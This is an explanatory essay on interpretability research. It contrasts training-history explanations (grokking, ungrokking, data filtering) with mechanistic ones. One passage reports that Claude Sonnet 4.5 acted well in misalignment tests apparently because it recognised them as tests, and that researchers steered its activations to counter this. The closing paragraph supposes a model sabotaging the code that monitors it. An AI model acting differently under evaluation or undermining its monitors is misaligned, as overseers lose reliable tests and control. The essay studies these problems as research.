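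Suppose memorising takes 2 units of weight for every 100 examples, while the rule takes 30 units however many examples there are. The rule then takes less weight than memorising once there are more than 1,500 examples. These numbers are invented, but the theory implies that such a critical dataset size exists. Grokking occurs above it if the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises the examples.

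The researchers tested four predictions on addition modulo 113:

- Memorising should become less efficient with more data, while the rule should not. They confirmed this by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data to learn the rule.
- A network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples. This happened, with a sharp change in accuracy as the smaller dataset crossed the critical size. The researchers call it ungrokking.
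- The strength of weight decay should not affect how much the network forgets, because it makes both circuits more expensive in the same proportion. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs did so.

Ungrokking is the most impressive result. Networks often forget old skills when they learn new material, but these networks lost a skill when researchers only removed examples from their training data. An ordinary training curve would give no reason to expect this, but the theory predicted that it would happen and roughly how small the dataset had to be. The result also helps answer both critics and defenders of the redundancy argument, because a claim about a network's parts correctly predicted the effect of a different training history.

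The fourth prediction is weaker because the theory allowed middling accuracy but didn't require it. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the runs with middling accuracy would have learned the rule completely with more training. The theory is also incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce.

It is more doubtful that the explanation transfers to language models. It requires one kind of solution that is quick to learn but inefficient and another that is slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to have many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, which would make the transition less sharp. *Beyond Progress Measures* notes that researchers have seen grokking in only a limited number of classification tasks. Nanda and colleagues add that their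 analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply to small networks on one task. We therefore can't assume that a large model that suddenly acquires an ability has been through the same three phases.

### What history can't supply on its own

Training history explains tendencies better than single outputs. The Nerdy reward may explain why a model is prone to mention goblins, but not why it does so in one answer about tax and not in the next. Influence functions can suggest which training examples made a particular output more likely. They don't show which words in the prompt triggered it, or what happened inside the model between the prompt and the answer. Finding that out requires studying the model as it processes the prompt.

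A record of checkpoints also can't reveal a behaviour that no test triggered. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an investigator who tests it with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of catching the misbehaviour. Running the same prompts on all 154 Pythia checkpoints would barely change that chance, though the long series of clean results could seem reassuring. Methods such as crosscoders don't need a test for a specific behaviour, but they still need text that activates the relevant feature.

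Training data can sometimes help establish what a model doesn't know. The *Deep Ignorance* models lacked dangerous biological knowledge because the relevant text was left out of their training data, which is stronger assurance than a test that finds no such knowledge. But this works only when an investigator knows what to exclude and can recognise it in the data, and subliminal learning can make it impossible to recognise.

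Finally, a model's history doesn't show what will happen if someone edits the model. Knowing when an attention head formed, or which data produced it, doesn't show whether other heads would take over its function if it were removed. An edit can also create a set of weights that no training run would have reached. In the second formula above, the edit bypasses $p(\theta \mid h)$, so only the first factor matters.

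### The case for starting with mechanism

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding a network's mechanisms should let us predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve a practical goal such as controlling it. They give the example of image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model may do well on test photographs, but anyone who knows how it works can predict that it will do poorly on photographs of fish in the sea.

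They also argue that networks often solve problems in ways people would not expect. The addition network, for example, uses trigonometry, but its training data contain only sums, so even a complete training history would not reveal its method.

The most ambitious goal is to show that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. This would directly address the problem of untested prompts, but it requires a nearly complete account of the model's parts. A more modest version would list the model's components and check that none relates to, for example, bioweapons. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability had so far produced few tools that developers use to make leading models safer. They also want the field to include the study of how mechanisms change during training.

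Some mechanistic researchers have since lowered their ambitions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team run by Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study, has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses tasks it can measure on current models as stand-ins for later safety problems.

One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly in tests of misalignment, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts that said it was in a test with those on prompts that said it was talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference from its activations made the model treat the tests as real, which made them informative again. This required access to the model's internals, but nothing close to a full account of its mechanisms.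 A history of the behaviour might have explained how the model came to recognise tests, but would not have given the researchers a way to suppress that recognition.

Nanda reports that sparse autoencoders are useful for suggesting unexpected explanations, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Nanda's team has begun reading transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, which is closer to studying training history than mechanism.

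Whether such work counts as mechanistic depends on the definition. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four current uses of the word. The narrowest covers only research that identifies causal steps inside a network between input and output. A broader technical use covers any study of a network's internals. The other two are cultural. One refers to work by people in the mechanistic interpretability community, and the other to interpretability research of any kind.

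The grokking study meets the narrowest definition of "mechanistic". A list of feature descriptions, untested by intervention, meets only the broader technical definition and most needs the comparison with an untrained network. Reading training transcripts is mechanistic only in the cultural senses. Some apparent disagreements between historical and mechanistic researchers are therefore about labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the ambiguity reflects a division between two research communities, and add that mechanistic researchers often reinvent methods and rediscover findings from earlier work on interpreting language models.

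Nanda describes a case where an investigator would want both kinds of explanation. Suppose a model inserts a serious security flaw into the code that monitors it. This might be sabotage or confusion, and developers would need a rigorous account of what happened before they could decide how to respond. Studying the model's activations as it wrote the code could help them tell the two apart. They would need the model's training history to find out whether other models trained on the same data are likely to do the same thing.
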